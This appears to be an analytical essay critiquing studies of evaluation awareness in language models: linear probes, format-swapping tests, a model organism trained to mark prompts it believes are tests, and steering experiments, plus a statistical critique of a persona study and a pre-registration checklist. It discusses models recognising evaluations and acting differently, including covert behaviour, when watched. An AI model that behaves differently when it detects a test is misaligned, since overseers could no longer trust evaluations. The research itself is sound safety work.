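In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) compared probes of 11 models with the models' own answers, using 400 texts, half from evaluations and half from deployment (ordinary use). The largest gap was in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. A probe separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.873, but the model's accuracy was 0.508 when it classified them itself.

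AUROC measures how well a score ranks the texts and needs no cut-off, whereas accuracy depends on where the model sets the cut-off. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.873 would correspond to about 79% accuracy at the best cut-off, still far above the model's 51%. For Gemma 2 2B, the same conversion turns an AUROC of 0.756 into 69%, which is below the model's own accuracy of 77%.

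The probe also had advantages, because Manek reported the best layer for each model and didn't require higher scores to mean "evaluation" rather than "deployment". Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the texts, or about 240, so the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 44% to 57%. A fairer comparison would calculate an AUROC from the model's scores for the words "evaluation" and "deployment". A similar comparison of YES and NO scores showed what the small model could do with the logic questions.

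Another of Manek's results suggests that some probes respond to vocabulary. The best layer for Qwen 2.5 14B was at a relative depth of 0.021, which in a 48-layer model is the input to the first layer, before the model has combined any words. A score averaged over the words at that point can only depend on which words the text contains. Manek suggests that larger models represent the evaluation context early, but word choice is a simpler explanation.

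Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probes with the outputs of six larger models. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The probes distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models, random directions did better than the probe.

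The low correlations are partly unavoidable. If only a fraction p of the outputs mention a test, the rank correlation can't exceed about √[3p(1 − p)]. This limit is 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (6.1% of outputs) and 0.07 for the model that mentioned them least often (0.17%). The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative than the 0.19 correlation.

#### Three explanations and their predictions

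Someone who trusts the probes can say that the models recognise tests without mentioning them, while a sceptic can say that the probes respond to the format of benchmark questions. The activations may also distinguish tests from ordinary use without the model using that information. These three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Probe score for a real request in test format | Probe score for a test in the form of a chat | Effect of removing the signal from the model |
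|---|---|---|---|
| Unspoken recognition | Low, if the model can tell that the request is real | High, if the model can tell that it is a test | Behaviour in tests moves towards behaviour in ordinary use |
| Sensitivity to format | High | Low | Changes only where behaviour depends on format |
| Information present but unused | Low | High | None |

The conditions in the first row matter. People recognise exams partly by their format, so a model might genuinely mistake a real request for a test if it looks like one.

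#### Swapping the formats

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the first two columns on Llama 3.1 8B. She first trained probes in the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from chat messages of similar length. She then tested them on chat messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and on the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark. She trained a second set of probes on all four kinds of text, so that format no longer predicted the label.

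| Prompts | Flagged as evaluation, usual training | Flagged as evaluation, all four kinds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probes tracked format almost perfectly. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal, academic tone had practically no effect, so the fixed layout mattered, not the style of language.

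Devbunova's conclusion that the second set of probes learned the underlying concept is less convincing. She tested them on new prompts from the same four collections, so the probes may have learned to recognise the collections instead. The probes also flagged none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, although all of them are tests.

Another weakness, which she partly acknowledges by calling some of the data proxies, is that her labels record where a prompt came from rather than how the model interpreted it. The first line of a dialogue may contain no sign of a test, and a probe that accurately tracked recognition should then score it low. A model may also reasonably mistake a rewritten chat message for a benchmark question. The study therefore shows that the usual probes can't distinguish recognition from format, but it doesn't show that the model recognised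 nothing.

#### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues tried to get a label for each prompt by training a model organism. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed mentions of evaluation and the sign from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

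In the main tests, the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family. The model used the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU (a set of multiple-choice questions), 14.8% of its answers to real user messages and 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench. The sign depends on more than format, because telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, and telling it that it wasn't lowered all three figures to below 1%.

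The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used linear probes, the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, and Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. All came from the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The best version of each gave these AUCs just before the model began its reasoning:

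| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user messages | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The last two are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. The scores on BIG-Bench Hard mean little because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

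A defender of the probes could reply that the sign doesn't track recognition, and there is some evidence for this. The sign was most common on benchmarks with structured answers, and the later training used benchmark answers with the sign and user conversations without it, which may have taught the model a rule about format. On tool-use tasks, the model rarely used the sign even after being told that it was being evaluated (6.3% and 0.4% on two benchmarks). But anyone who rejects the sign as a label for this reason must also reject the 0.79 and 0.82 on user messages as evidence for the methods. They should also say what label they would accept, because otherwise no result could count against a probe.

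#### Does the model use the information?

Heidari and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction made it mention tests more often, raising the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Donnelly and colleagues used a direction from the same earlier research as Heidari's. Their direction predicted the sign no better than chance (median AUC of 0.49), but steering with it raised the sign's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%.

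These results are evidence that the models can use such information, but not that they do so when nobody intervenes, because a direction built from prompts about an AI evaluator may act like an added sentence announcing one. Removing the signal is the better test. Steering the organism away from evaluation reduced the sign on user messages from 14.8% to 0.9%, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. Other evidence is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it hardly changed the answers of open-weight models.

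Sensitivity to format is therefore the best explanation for probes trained on benchmark questions and chat messages. Models may still recognise tests without saying so, and the figures for Opus 4.6 are a reason to look for this. Anyone who claims that a particular model does this should predict that removing the signal will worsen its behaviour in tests but not change its behaviour with real users, and then check both predictions.

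### When a difference of scale is no explanation

Simple algebra is sometimes enough to reject an explanation. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) used two methods to estimate 26 psychological traits from each of 5,001 Reddit posts. One method counted words from emotion word lists, and the other had GPT-4o identify psychological patterns. In both, GPT-4o then answered questionnaires as if it had written the post. The two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. Harry and colleagues attribute this to a difference in calibration, meaning that the methods produce different absolute values. But adding a constant to one method's scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change the correlation, so a difference of that kind can't explain the result.

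That can't be the reason. Suppose one method's scores X become a + bX, where b is positive. Adding a changes neither the covariance with the other method's scores Y nor the standard deviation. Multiplying by b multiplies both by b, which cancels:

r(a + bX, Y) = b·cov(X, Y) / (b·s_X·s_Y) = r(X, Y)

The human rater and the judge model correlated at 0.99 even though their figures differed by about ten points, because a linear distortion doesn't lower a correlation. A nonlinear distortion can, for instance if one method gives most posts the lowest possible score, but that is a different explanation and needs its own evidence.

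Harry and colleagues also support their explanation with the correlation between the two methods across the 26 traits of a single post, which averages 0.71. But they calculate it from scores before normalisation, so zero is the wrong baseline, as it was for the simulated personas, because traits that usually score high with both methods raise the correlation for every post. After normalisation, the two methods' scores for the same trait have an average product of just 0.06, the same as the average correlation per trait, so little agreement about individual posts would be left. Correlating each post's profile from one method with a different post's profile from the other would show how much of the 0.71 comes from traits' usual scores.

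Both methods found higher neuroticism in posts from a forum about suicide, along with four other expected differences between forums. Averages over many posts can differ as expected even when the scores for single posts are mostly noise. Noise is therefore a better explanation of the 0.06. Rerunning each method on the same posts would test this. Noise would also affect the paper's main finding, that 74% of the variation lies within people rather than between them, because the 74% includes measurement error.

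### What to write down before a comparison

Most of these problems are easier to avoid than to repair. Before comparing two methods, a researcher should write down:

1. What the method measures, in a full sentence, and the models, languages and prompts for which it should work.
2. How often the methods should agree if the method is valid, and how often if it isn't.
3. Which cases to exclude. The rule must not depend on whether the methods agreed.
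4. The most likely excuses for a disagreement, with a check for each that doesn't use the method.
5. The result that would count against the method, and what will happen then.

For a probe that supposedly detects evaluation awareness, the researcher might write in the first entry that the probe detects tests in any format. The fourth entry might list shortened prompts as a possible excuse, to be checked by measuring the length of each input. The fifth might state that the claim fails if the probe flags more than 20% of real requests in benchmark format. The usual probes in Devbunova's study flagged 94.5% of such requests, so they would have failed.

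Suppose the second entry gives the rates from the earlier calculation, 80% agreement for a valid method and 30% for an invalid one. With ten comparisons, a sensible rule is to count six or more agreements for the method and five or fewer against it. A valid method would then fail 3.3% of the time, and an invalid one would pass 4.7% of the time. A researcher who gets three agreements and then thinks of a new explanation should still report that the method failed. They can include the explanation in the plan for the next comparison, along with a prediction based on it.
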